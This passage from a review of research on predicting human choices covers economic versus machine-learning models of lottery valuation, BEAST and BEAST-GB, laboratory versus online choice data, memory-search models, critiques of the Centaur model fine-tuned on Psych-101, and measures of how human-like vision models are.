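If δ is 1 and γ is 0.6, for example, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.21 and a 90% chance gets a weight of 0.79. Assuming no distortion in the value of money, a person with these weights would value a 10% chance of $100 at $21 and a 90% chance at $79. The function v has two more parameters, one for gains and one for losses, so the model has four in total.

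The flexible methods were random forests and kernel regression. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize is above $20, and predicts a single value for each group. Kernel regression predicts from the training lotteries, giving more weight to those that resemble the new one.

Andrews and colleagues first trained and tested each model on data from the same pool. Both flexible methods had a lower error than both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools, but the differences were small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility theory's was 1.21 times the random forest's. Flexible methods often do well when there is plenty of data from the setting being predicted. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with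 machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on decisions from more than 2,400 two-player games, and it predicted people's choices better than the leading theories did. The question of how well models predict outside their training data also applies to comparisons of Centaur with cognitive models.

Andrews and colleagues fitted each model to one pool and tested it on another, for every possible pair of pools. They scored each transfer by dividing the model's error in the new pool by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to that pool directly. If the transferred model has an error of $5 and the best method has an error of $2, the score is 2.5. A score of 1 means that the transferred model did as well as the best method, even though only the best method was fitted to the test pool.

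The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but the random forest's bad cases were much worse. On the same pair of pools, its error was sometimes far higher than prospect theory's and rarely far lower. The economic models kept their advantage when the team treated each of the 14 papers as a single pool. The advantage shrank when the team trained the models on three pools at a time instead of one, which suggests that more varied training data can partly make up for the lack of theory.

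### When structure helps

The pools differed in both their participants and their lotteries. To separate the two effects, Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 30 pools from the cross-country study. People in 29 of these pools had valued the same 27 lotteries, and people in the last had valued 23 of them. The methods' ranges of error in dollars were now indistinguishable. Prospect theory and the random forest still differed in their scores relative to the best achievable error, but by less than before. The random forest therefore transferred to new people about as well as the economic models did, and fell behind them mainly on new lotteries.

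Andrews and colleagues explain why with a made-up example:

| Pool | Lottery | People's value | Expected utility fitted to pool 1 | Decision tree fitted to pool 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% chance of $10, otherwise nothing | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| 2 | 50% chance of $10, otherwise nothing | $4 | $3 | $3 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $20, otherwise $10 | $11 | Just under $11 | $3 |

The second pool has different people but the same lottery, and both models make the same error. The third pool has a new lottery, and expected utility theory can predict its value using the first pool's answer. If the subjective value of a prize z is zᵃ, that answer requires 0.5 × 10ᵃ = 3ᵃ, so a is about 0.58. Applying the same exponent to the new lottery gives a value close to people's. The decision tree was fitted to only one lottery, so it predicts $3 for every lottery.

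The tree's prediction makes no sense, because the new lottery pays at least $10. Neither economic model can make this mistake, since both calculate a kind of weighted average of the two prizes, which must lie between them. The flexible methods could make it because a random forest only averages values from its training data, and the kernel regression's predictions fall towards zero for lotteries very unlike those in training. Some of the economic models' advantage may therefore come from the fact that nobody values a lottery below its worst prize or above its best. A fairer comparison would use a flexible method that predicts where between the two prizes a person's value lies.

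The random forest did especially badly when trained on any of three pools in which only the probabilities varied. The prizes were always the same, so it could learn nothing about the effect of prize size. Its error averaged 5.47 times that of prospect theory with these training pools, compared with 1.43 times with the others. The three pools account for 129 of the 1,892 pairs, or about 7%, which is more than the 5% of scores above the 95th percentile. The 95th percentile of 6.42 may therefore be due in large part to three unusual experiments, though the random forest also did worse than prospect theory on average in the rest.

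The results show that the right structure helps a model extrapolate, but they provide little evidence about whether a human-like process does. Prospect theory describes the choices people make but is only weakly a model of how they make them. Its formula raises probabilities to a power, but this is not meant to describe what people do in their heads. Expected utility theory is even further from a process model, since it began as an account of how people should choose. Although it fitted these data worse than prospect theory did, both theories transferred better than the flexible methods.

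### Combining theory with machine learning

BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, comes closer to describing a process. Ido Erev and colleagues designed it to predict choices across a wide range of gambles. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) describes BEAST as simulating a person who estimates each option's expected value, imagines a few possible outcomes and adds their average to the estimate, along with some random noise. The person imagines outcomes in one of four ways.

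Suppose the choice is between $3 for certain and a 10% chance of $32, which is worth $3.20 on average. If the simulated person draws three outcomes according to their true probabilities, there is a 73% chance that all three will be zero, which makes the $3 look better. A second way of sampling treats all outcomes as equally likely, which makes the gamble look far more attractive than it is. The other two ways of sampling favour the $3. One considers only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, and the other focuses on the worst outcome. The researchers simulate many people to predict how often real people will choose each option.

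*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a competition to predict such choices. Teams could train their models on 210 problems and had to submit them before the organisers released the 60 test problems. The winner, later named BEAST-GB, is a machine-learning algorithm that combines many decision trees. Its inputs include the details of each gamble, BEAST's prediction and 13 other features based on the psychological ideas behind BEAST.

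The organisers expressed accuracy as the number of people a researcher would have to observe before those people's average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. BEAST-GB scored 23.7. A variant of BEAST without machine learning came second with 22.7, which was not significantly worse. The only entry that used no psychological theory came 16th out of 20 with 15.2.

Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with older theories on the problems that had no feedback and no unknown probabilities. BEAST, the more process-like model, did better, scoring 15.2 while the better of two versions of prospect theory scored 7.2. But the test problems came from the same broad family of gambles as the training problems, and the participants came from the same two universities.

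Later analyses took BEAST further from home. They used a measure called completeness, which Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, defines as

(baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

If random guessing has an error of 0.10, the best possible model has an error of 0.02 and a given model has an error of 0.04, the given model's completeness is (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.10 − 0.02), or 75%.

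With its original parameters, BEAST reached 88.9% on the competition data, but fell to 65.8% on choices13k, a large dataset collected online, and to 36% on a collection of 15 experiments by different researchers. A version of prospect theory reached 93.8% on that last collection, reversing the earlier ranking. But the comparison favoured prospect theory, because researchers had fitted it to individual participants in those experiments, while BEAST kept its original parameters.

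Part of the problem was that BEAST gives a lot of weight to expected value, and people in many of those 15 experiments were not very sensitive to it. BEAST still put the choices in roughly the right order. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.82 with how often people chose each option. On choices13k, a modified version of BEAST with refitted parameters reached 88.3%, about the same as an unconstrained neural network. The assumed process may therefore have carried over better than its parameter values. Popov would count this as a failure, because a complete theory should not need new parameter values for each dataset.

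BEAST-GB can correct such errors because it learns from the new data how to use BEAST's prediction. It reached 94.8% on the 15 experiments, slightly but significantly above the best version of prospect theory. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), the journal version, concludes that theory can improve predictions even where the theory alone predicts badly.

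This success is weak evidence that people sample outcomes as BEAST assumes, because a theory's predictions are useful inputs if they distinguish between gambles, even when they are wrong. Plonsky and colleagues point out that an algorithm based on decision trees could use the opposite of BEAST's prediction equally well. If BEAST predicted that 80% of people would choose an option and 20% did, the algorithm would learn to reverse the figure.

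The theory contributed something that the algorithm could not easily learn without it. With all the training data from choices13k, removing BEAST's prediction hardly affected BEAST-GB's accuracy, but removing the psychological features made it significantly less accurate. Those features include the chance that one gamble will pay more than the other.

Plonsky and colleagues then trained BEAST-GB on 14 of the 15 experiments and tested it on the one left out. Its completeness averaged 85.3%. Because some gambles appeared in more than one experiment, BEAST-GB could also be compared with a strong alternative: predicting how often people will choose a gamble from how often people in other experiments chose it. BEAST-GB's error was 10% lower than this method's, and none of the 53 existing models in the comparison beat the method. BEAST-GB could outperform it partly because each observed choice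 rate comes from a limited number of people, while the model also draws on their choices in other gambles. But the comparison did not include the same algorithm without its psychological inputs, so it cannot show how much of the transfer was due to theory.

### From the laboratory to the internet

*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models trained on choices13k also predict choices in the laboratory, and whether models trained on laboratory data predict the choices in choices13k. The choices13k dataset covers more than 13,000 problems that people answered online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The older laboratory data, from a 2015 competition, cover 150 problems and 446 people.

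The laboratory data include so few problems that a neural network trained only on them would learn too many accidental details. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) proposes training the network first on a large set of choices simulated by BEAST and then on real ones. Thomas and colleagues used this method for some of their networks. The table shows the typical error in predicting the percentage of people who chose a gamble, calculated as the square root of their reported mean squared error.

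| Model | Human data used | Error on 2015 laboratory test | Error on 2018 laboratory test | Error on online test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | Laboratory | 9.9 points | 8.7 | 15.9 |
| Random forest with psychological features | Laboratory | 10.5 | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| Network first trained on BEAST | Laboratory | 7.3 | 8.0 | 16.6 |
| Network first trained on BEAST | Online | 11.7 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| Network without BEAST | Online | 13.9 | 15.4 | 11.4 |

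The error of the network that did best on the laboratory data more than doubled on the online data. BEAST's error also rose a lot, and the two models were almost equally inaccurate there. The random forest with psychological features did better than both, so assuming a particular process gave no clear advantage here. The larger dataset didn't produce a more general model either, since networks trained on the online choices did worse on the laboratory data than BEAST did.

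Starting with BEAST seems to have helped the networks trained online. It reduced their error on all three tests, including from 15.4 to 12.5 points on the 2018 test. But BEAST's parameters came from the 2015 laboratory data, so its simulated choices gave the networks indirect information about the laboratory setting, which may explain some of the improvement.

Thomas and colleagues investigated why the two kinds of data differed. Online participants chose more evenly between the options than laboratory participants did, even when one gamble was clearly better. The team suspected that more of the online participants were guessing or choosing carelessly. They modified the network trained on laboratory data by assuming that some people guess at random and adding noise to everyone else's choices. This reduced its error on the online data from 16.6 to 12.4 points, the best result for any model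 not trained on those data, but it raised the error on the 2015 laboratory test from 7.3 to 12.0 points.

If this explanation is right, people may have weighed the gambles similarly in both settings but chosen less carefully online. A model of careful choice would then mispredict the online responses even if it described careful choice perfectly. The noise account explains a difference the researchers had already found, so a stricter test would be to predict how noisy a new group's choices will be before seeing them.

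### Searching memory in made-up categories

Studies of memory search offer a more natural kind of new setting, because researchers can change the category whose members people list. In *Lexical Search Dynamics in Taxonomic, Thematic, and Ad hoc Categories*, Hambric, Jones and Kumar ran the fluency task with six categories, giving people one minute to type each list. Animals and occupations are natural categories, whose members share many features. Things at the beach and things in a classroom are thematic categories, whose members belong to the same scene. Excuses for being late and things to rescue from a burning home are ad hoc categories, which people have to put together for a particular purpose.

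The researchers analysed between 501 and 616 lists per category. They tried several versions of the foraging model that Hills and colleagues had applied to lists of animals. Some versions used similarity in sound, which might lead a person from "biologist" to "psychologist", as well as word frequency and similarity in meaning. The researchers combined each version with several rules for locating switches and picked the best combination for each category. They measured its fit as the improvement in BIC over a model that picks words at random.

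| Category | Best version of the foraging model | Median improvement over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | With sound, within clusters only | 69.7 |
| Occupations | With sound throughout | 32.2 |
| Things in a classroom | Without sound | 18.5 |
| Things at the beach | Without sound | 16.1 |
| Things to rescue from a burning home | Without sound | 9.2 |
| Excuses for being late | Without sound | 3.0 |

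The model therefore describes animal naming well but is barely better than chance for excuses. Even for occupations, which are not an ad hoc category, the improvement was less than half of that for animals. Judging the model on animals alone, as most studies have done, greatly overestimates how well it describes memory search in general.

Some of the decline occurs because the improvement is summed over all the words in a list, and people named fewer things in the ad hoc categories. But if the model had worked equally well for each word, halving the length of an animal list would only have reduced the improvement to about 35, still far more than 3 or 9.

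A bigger problem may be the similarity scores that the model uses. Hambric and colleagues took them from a program that represents short texts as vectors. It gave "snow storm" and "ice storm" a similarity of 0.64, but "slept in" and "forgot to set alarm" only 0.24, even though the last two are closely related as excuses. A person could search for excuses exactly as the model assumes, moving from one similar item to the next, and the model would still predict the list badly because its similarity scores are wrong. The poor fit might also mean that people search differently when they have to invent the category. Earlier work by Lawrence Barsalou suggests that some things stay the same, since people still tend to name the most typical members of an ad hoc category first.

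The researchers chose the best model separately for each category, so the study does not test transfer in the sense Busemeyer and Wang proposed. If anything, this makes the results for ad hoc categories look better than a true prediction would. The same data would allow the stricter test, because each participant named members of all six categories. Researchers could estimate how much a person relies on similarity and frequency when naming animals, then use those weights to predict that person's list of excuses.

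## What the Centaur model shows about imitation without a theory of process

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on the choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Unlike BEAST and the foraging model, Centaur does not start from a theory of how people decide. If such a model matches people's responses in unfamiliar settings, then a model can do so without anyone building a human-like process into it. Such a process could still develop during training, so researchers have also looked for signs of one.

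The experiments make up a dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices. Binz and colleagues rewrote each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. In one task, the text offers either 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4 points, then records which one the participant picked. Fine-tuning counted only errors in predicting the participants' responses, so the model did not learn to imitate the rest of the text. Llama's own parameters stayed fixed while fine-tuning adjusted roughly 100 million added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

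Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants in each experiment for testing. For these people, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44 per response, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for cognitive models designed for the particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the response a person made, while the other models gave it 56% or 57%. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

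The comparison with cognitive models gave Centaur an advantage. Each cognitive model used the same parameter values for everyone, whereas Centaur received a person's earlier choices before each prediction and could learn that person's habits from them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually fit cognitive models to each participant separately.

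### New stories, options and kinds of task

Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The first was a version of the two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships. In the usual version, people choose a spaceship, which takes them to one of two planets, and then choose an alien who may give them treasure. The second was a three-armed bandit task, in which people choose repeatedly between three options with uncertain rewards, like slot machines. The third used logical reasoning questions based on the admission test for American law schools. The table shows the negative log-likelihoods.

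| New setting | Closest material in Psych-101 | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets | The same task with spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three-armed bandit | Bandits with two options, and with more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | Probabilistic and causal reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because responses are harder to predict when there are more options. The cognitive models kept the parameter values fitted to the most similar experiment in Psych-101, so this is close to the strict test that Busemeyer and Wang proposed. On the three-armed bandit, the cognitive model did little better than the 1.10 expected from guessing. This poor result exaggerates Centaur's lead, so the gap of 0.20 between Centaur and Llama is a better guide to what fine-tuning contributed.

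For logical reasoning, Binz and colleagues had no cognitive model to compare with Centaur, because no task in the training data was similar enough to fit one. The result shows that fine-tuning on other tasks helped, but without an estimate of how predictable people's responses were, it doesn't show how much of their predictable behaviour Centaur captured.

The team tested Centaur on six more experiments, covering topics such as moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur predicted people's behavior significantly better than Llama did in five of them. In the sixth, which involved long sequences of decisions, the difference was not significant.

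In many of these experiments, people and Centaur did not receive the same input. Participants may have seen pictures or had to respond to events as they happened, while Centaur read a text description. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that nobody had given the text versions to people. Until someone does, it will be hard to tell whether a difference between Centaur and people comes from how each responds or from the translation into text.

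### Response times and brain activity

Centaur's training data included only people's choices, so matching people in other ways would suggest that it had learned more than their responses. Binz and colleagues began with response times. According to Hick's law, people take longer to respond when they are more uncertain. Entropy measures a model's uncertainty about a choice. It is 0.69 when the model gives two options equal probabilities and 0.33 when it gives one of them 90%.

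The team used these entropies to predict nearly four million response times. The statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation with Centaur's entropies, 75% with Llama's and 77% with those of the cognitive models. These percentages include the effect of adjusting for groups in the data, such as individual participants, so the differences between them are more informative than their size. The percentages also depend on the method. Binz and colleagues took logarithms of the times and entropies in this analysis but did not report doing so in their 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, where the figures were 58%, 40% and 38%.

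The researchers also compared the models' internal activations with brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. At every layer they tested, Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's did. This included activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that responds when a reward is better or worse than expected.

Centaur was not trained to match response times or brain activity. Learning to imitate choices might still produce some resemblance to human processing as a by-product, because a network that predicts choices may come to compute some of the same quantities as people, such as how good an option is or how closely matched the options are.

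However, both results could also follow from better prediction of choices. A model that predicts how people's choices will divide can also estimate which decisions are difficult, and people respond slowly to those. The brain predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed the keys with their right hands. Binz and colleagues suggest that this accuracy may reflect how well Centaur predicts the choice.

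A second brain study avoided this problem because its five participants read sentences without making any choices. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between the model's activations and brain activity by 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and the improvement was not significant in any single layer. This is little evidence that fine-tuning made the model's processing more human-like in general.

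### Predicting a person and acting like one

In the tests of prediction, Centaur always received the participant's real earlier choices. Namazova and colleagues explain why this can hide a serious failure. Suppose a person repeats their previous choice 90% of the time. A model that gives repeats a 90% probability has a negative log-likelihood of only 0.33, much better than the 0.69 for guessing. But if the model is given its own earlier choices instead, it will mostly repeat its first choice, regardless of the rewards.

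Open-loop simulation tests for this by having the model respond to its own earlier choices. Binz and colleagues simulated the horizon task this way. In this task, people make four choices dictated by the experimenter, then either one or six free choices between two options. People explore more when they have six choices left, because learning about the less familiar option is then more useful. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and sought information to a similar degree. The two averages were statistically equivalent to within 3 points, a lenient margin given that the standard deviation among people was 2.9 points.

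Namazova and colleagues simulated the same task but measured how often Centaur chose the better option at each point. Centaur did not reproduce the difference between having one free choice and having six. Its choices also did not improve over the six trials as much as people's do when they move from exploring to using what they have learned. Centaur's average score could therefore look human while the effect the task was designed to measure was missing. The horizon task was part of Psych-101, so unfamiliar material did not cause the failure.

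A second simulation used a reversal task in which one option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the probabilities swapped after 50 trials. People usually change their choice within several trials of the swap, but in some runs Centaur never switched, and in others it alternated almost at random. On average, Llama's choices changed in a more human-like way than Centaur's, even though Centaur was better at predicting the next choice in a given sequence.

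This suggests that fine-tuning improved prediction but damaged the model's own behaviour. Two things weaken this evidence: the sequences came from a simple learning model rather than from people, and the Llama in this comparison had received extra training to follow instructions, unlike the version Binz and colleagues used to build Centaur.

The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Psych-101. People must work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. A specialised cognitive model outperformed Centaur at prediction and simulation. Centaur made far more errors than people when it ran unaided, both by keeping to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

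The comparison of predictions was less fair to Centaur than the one on the three-armed bandit, because the researchers had fitted the specialised model to people's choices in the card task. It is therefore weak evidence about which model would transfer better to a task new to both. Centaur's errors in simulation are more damaging because, regardless of how the other model performed, they show that Centaur did not respond as people do on an unfamiliar task.

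### What information the predictions use

The original paper contains some evidence that Centaur relies on patterns in earlier choices. Binz and colleagues estimated a human ceiling for the gambles in choices13k and for choices between money now and more money later. Centaur's predictions went well above the ceiling, which was possible because the standard estimate ignores connections between a person's successive choices, and Centaur can use them. When the team had Centaur predict each response separately, it only matched the cognitive models, at about half the ceiling. In these two experiments, its advantage over the cognitive models therefore came from seeing the rest of the session.

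Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested the effects of the choice history and the task description separately. Centaur could outperform cognitive models even without the task description, but it did worse in other tasks when they removed the choice history. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so a good model should use these tendencies. But someone's habit of repeating choices is little help in predicting how they will respond to a new kind of problem.

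In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the input on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. In one condition, they removed the instructions but kept the trial-by-trial record. In another, they replaced the instructions with a command to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did in all four tasks under both conditions. When the input contained only the sequence of choices, Centaur outperformed the cognitive models in two of the four tasks.

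Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. However, removing the instructions left a lot of information in the text. In one task, the remaining text still described each tree, the decision to plant or reject it, and the points the other decision would have earned. A reader could work out the aim of the task from a few such trials.

The instruction to answer "J" is also a doubtful test. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant would do, and the text went on to show a participant who was not following the instruction. A person trying to predict that participant would ignore the instruction too. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it made some use of the information those conditions removed.

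*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (August 2026) reports a finer set of tests. The researchers fine-tuned 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed different parts of the text for eight of them. They ran these tests on 32 experiments and could score 27. Their measure of how much of a model's predictive success remained was

R = (ln k − error with altered text) / (ln k − error with full text),

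where the error is the negative log-likelihood and ln k is the error from guessing among k options. Suppose that there are two options, so guessing gives 0.69. If removing the instructions raises a model's error from 0.45 to 0.49, R is 0.20 / 0.24, or about 0.83.

| What the text contained | Average R |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices, with placeholders such as "some points" for what people saw and the outcomes | −0.12 |
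| Choices only, with a brief list of the possible responses | −0.26 |

Replacing what people saw and the outcomes with placeholders accounted for about three quarters of the total loss. This is strong evidence that choice history alone doesn't explain the models' success across Psych-101, though it may explain their success in a few tasks like those Xie and Zhu examined.

The size of the loss is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the strange wording. A model that only lacked information could give every option the same probability and score 0. Scores below 0 mean that the models gave high probabilities to wrong options, probably because text full of placeholders was unlike anything in their training.

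The researchers also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and each trial is independent. It did change them in a task about choosing between earlier and later rewards, where each offer depends on the person's last response. So these models use the details of a task and respond to order where it matters, but people might use the same details in a different way.

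### Tasks outside the training set

In the same study, the eight models compared most closely had similar errors on the familiar experiments in Psych-101, from 0.509 to 0.537. A reproduction of the original 70-billion-parameter Centaur scored 0.524. On 18 new experiments outside Psych-101, the eight models' errors ranged more widely, from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models did better.

All 14 fine-tuned models predicted Psych-101 better than the best model without fine-tuning, but only three did so on the new experiments. Models that were almost tied on Psych-101 were far apart on the new experiments, so fit to Psych-101 was a poor guide to agreement on new tasks. A measure of process might help predict that agreement, but the study did not include one, and model size already accounts for some of the difference between models.

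If Centaur had learned how individual people make decisions, a person's behaviour in one task should help it predict their behaviour in another. Psych-101 can't be used to test this because it doesn't link participants across experiments. For *Cross-Centaur* (2026), Asano, Suganuma and colleagues collected new data from 601 people, who each did several of 12 tasks. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on Psych-101 and then on the new data, training it to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's choices in another.

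The model used information about the individual. On tasks involving risk or delay, its error for people who were not in its training data was 0.790 when given their own choices from another task and 0.858 when given someone else's. But the gains were small when the researchers left the predicted task out of the new training data. Compared with the version trained only on Psych-101, the error fell by an average of about 0.006 across the 12 tasks and rose in three of them.

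Both versions did much better than the original model without fine-tuning, so most of the improvement came from Psych-101. Some of the tasks left out of the second stage of training, such as the two-armed bandit, also resemble experiments in Psych-101. The small gains suggest that the model learned little about individuals that carried over to these left-out tasks.

### Theories from simulated participants

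Binz and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply to the critics. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but they had not responded by the time it was published. The closest to a reply is *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, in which Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) ask whether an imperfect simulation of people can still lead to theories that apply to real people. The team includes researchers who worked on the original Centaur paper, as well as Strittmatter, who worked on the critique by Namazova and colleagues.

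The study used AutoCog, a system of language-model agents that develops psychological theories. The agents design experiments for which two theories predict different responses, collect responses, decide which theory fits them better and rewrite the other. In this study, all the responses came from Centaur, which simulated 25 participants in each of 50 experiments. The task was to choose between two products using up to five ratings of known reliability.

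The search began with two well-known theories. Take-the-best relies on the most reliable rating that differs between the products. Tallying counts how many ratings favour each product. After 25 rounds, the best new theory combined ideas from earlier work. In this theory, people check the ratings in order of reliability and may stop when they reach a relatively large difference. If they never stop, they choose by a weighted sum of all the ratings.

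Jagadish and colleagues tested the theories on ten experiments with real people. The best theory's root-mean-square error in predicting the percentage who chose a product was about 14 percentage points, compared with about 33 for take-the-best and 40 for tallying. Two theories that AutoCog had developed with human participants had errors of about 13 points, but they had an advantage because they came from these same ten experiments.

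This is a success on human data that the search did not use, but it is less clear how much of it was due to Centaur. The agents already had access to ideas from psychology, and the two starting theories were easy to improve on because they ignore the size of the differences between ratings. Running the search with an ordinary language model as the participant would show how much Centaur's training on human choices contributed.

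The task also avoided Centaur's known weaknesses. Psych-101 includes a simpler version of the task, in which each rating is either positive or negative. Participants received no feedback, and each choice was independent of the last, so Centaur did not have to adapt its behaviour as it must after a reversal. Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator needs to be accurate only where the competing theories make different predictions. They recommend switching to human participants when the theories become hard to tell apart or the experiments become less like Centaur's training data.

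### Agreement without a known process

A simple rule can predict people's choices as well as Centaur does. Binz and colleagues developed one for the version of the product task in Psych-101 by examining choices that Centaur predicted well and an earlier rule did not. The new rule takes a weighted average of two simple strategies. On a measure that penalises both prediction error and extra parameters, it scored 71.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, where lower is better. Unless Centaur has learned something like this rule, two very different procedures match people's choices about equally well on this task.

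Nobody has yet worked out what procedure Centaur follows, so it may be more human-like than its design suggests. In the two-step task, for example, some people return to a spaceship that led to treasure, which psychologists call model-free learning. Others consider which spaceship usually goes to the planet with the treasure, which is model-based learning. In open-loop simulations, Centaur produced both styles and mixtures of them, in proportions similar to people's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for model-based evaluation. But a network can learn a mechanism that nobody built in, and finding out whether Centaur has done so would require looking inside it.

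Orr and colleagues object to Centaur for much the same reason that Roberts and Pashler objected to flexible models in general. If the training data had shown memories becoming easier to recall as time passes, which no serious theory of human memory allows, a network like Centaur could have learned to predict that too. Its success in predicting human data is therefore weak evidence that it works the way people do.

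*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. According to a 2025 Science news article, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven, and could be prompted to respond in one millisecond. The University of Bristol, where Bowers works, also reports in *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* that the team found large differences from people in both tests.

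The response-time test is less informative, because Centaur can only output a number. The memory test is a serious problem for the view that imitating choices produces human-like processing. Psych-101 includes a digit-span task, so Centaur was trained on people's attempts to remember digits. A network can learn to predict the mistakes people make on lists of ordinary length without acquiring the limited memory that causes them, and the difference appears when the list is much longer.

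## Whether models with more human-like representations agree more with people

Centaur is only one model. To test the link more broadly, researchers measure how closely many models' internal activations resemble human data, then check whether the models with more human-like activations also respond more like people. Most of these comparisons use vision models, partly because researchers share large sets of images that people have already judged.

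### Three measures of similarity

When a network processes an image, the activations in one of its layers form a vector, which researchers call the network's representation of the image. Given images of an okapi, a zebra and a giraffe, researchers can measure how similar each pair is for the network by taking the cosine between the two vectors, and how similar it is for people by using their ratings.

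| Pair | Network | People |
|---|---|---|
| Okapi and zebra | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Okapi and giraffe | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Zebra and giraffe | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In an odd-one-out test, people see three items and pick the one least like the other two. The network's choice is the item left over once its two most similar items are paired. In this example, that is the giraffe. People would pick the zebra, so the network is wrong on this triplet. The network's score is the share of triplets on which its choice matches people's, and random guessing would score about one third.

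Researchers can also compare how the network and people rank all the pairs by similarity. Three items make only three pairs. The network and people agree on which pair is least similar but rank the other two in opposite order, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5. The network therefore fails the odd-one-out test but gets a moderate score on this one.

The third measure is how well the activations predict brain activity. Researchers record brain responses to a set of images, find the weighted sum of activations that best fits the responses to some of the images, and use it to predict the responses to the rest. The fitting can give a large weight to any activation that helps, so an activation that responded to long necks, for example, could help predict the brain's response to the giraffe even if it barely affected the similarities between the network's representations of the images.

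The odd-one-out score describes a network's activations, but it also measures agreement with people's choices. A study that uses it to measure how closely a network's representations resemble people's therefore needs different human responses as the outcome. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) used the score as the outcome. It found that larger networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, named objects more accurately but did not consistently match people's odd-one-out choices better.

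### Different measures favour different models

Vision models that score well on one measure of human-likeness can score poorly on another, which suggests that human-likeness is not a single property. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 80 vision models on 69 measures of similarity to human or animal data and found an average correlation of 0.198 between measures. The two models with the best overall scores ranked 71st and 75th at predicting brain activity. Noise in the measures probably explains some of the low correlation, but claims that resemblance predicts agreement still need to specify the kind of resemblance.

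More recent models show the same pattern. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on four visual tasks. Model rankings from different tasks had correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. One task, which ten people had also done, was to name objects from black silhouettes. On this task, 34 models were more accurate than people, but only four reached the average error consistency between two people (0.49).

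Fifteen of the models were vision networks whose odd-one-out choices the researchers calculated directly from activations. These networks' results come close to a test of the main question because the odd-one-out triplets were ordinary photographs, while the researchers measured agreement with people on silhouettes, which look very different. The table shows five of the networks.

| Network | Match with people's odd-one-out choices | Accuracy on silhouettes | Error consistency on silhouettes |
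|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50% | 75% | 0.45 |
| EVA02-CLIP | 46% | 66% | 0.22 |
| SigLIP | 46% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Swin | 39% | 80% | 0.37 |
| ViT | 30% | 76% | 0.22 |

Across all 15 networks, the published odd-one-out and error consistency scores have a rank correlation of about 0.5, but with so few networks the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.8. Accuracy on the silhouettes has a rank correlation of nearly 0.8 with error consistency. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between odd-one-out scores and error consistency falls to about 0.4, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample this small. The error consistency scores are also noisy because they come from only 80 images.

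The link is clearer between two models. In their 2024 study of error measures, Xu and colleagues found that pairs of models with similar activations tended to make similar errors. The correlations were strong within a single set of images but weaker when they pooled sets with different distortions. They had no brain recordings, so they could not test whether this also holds between a model and a person.

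### What many models have in common

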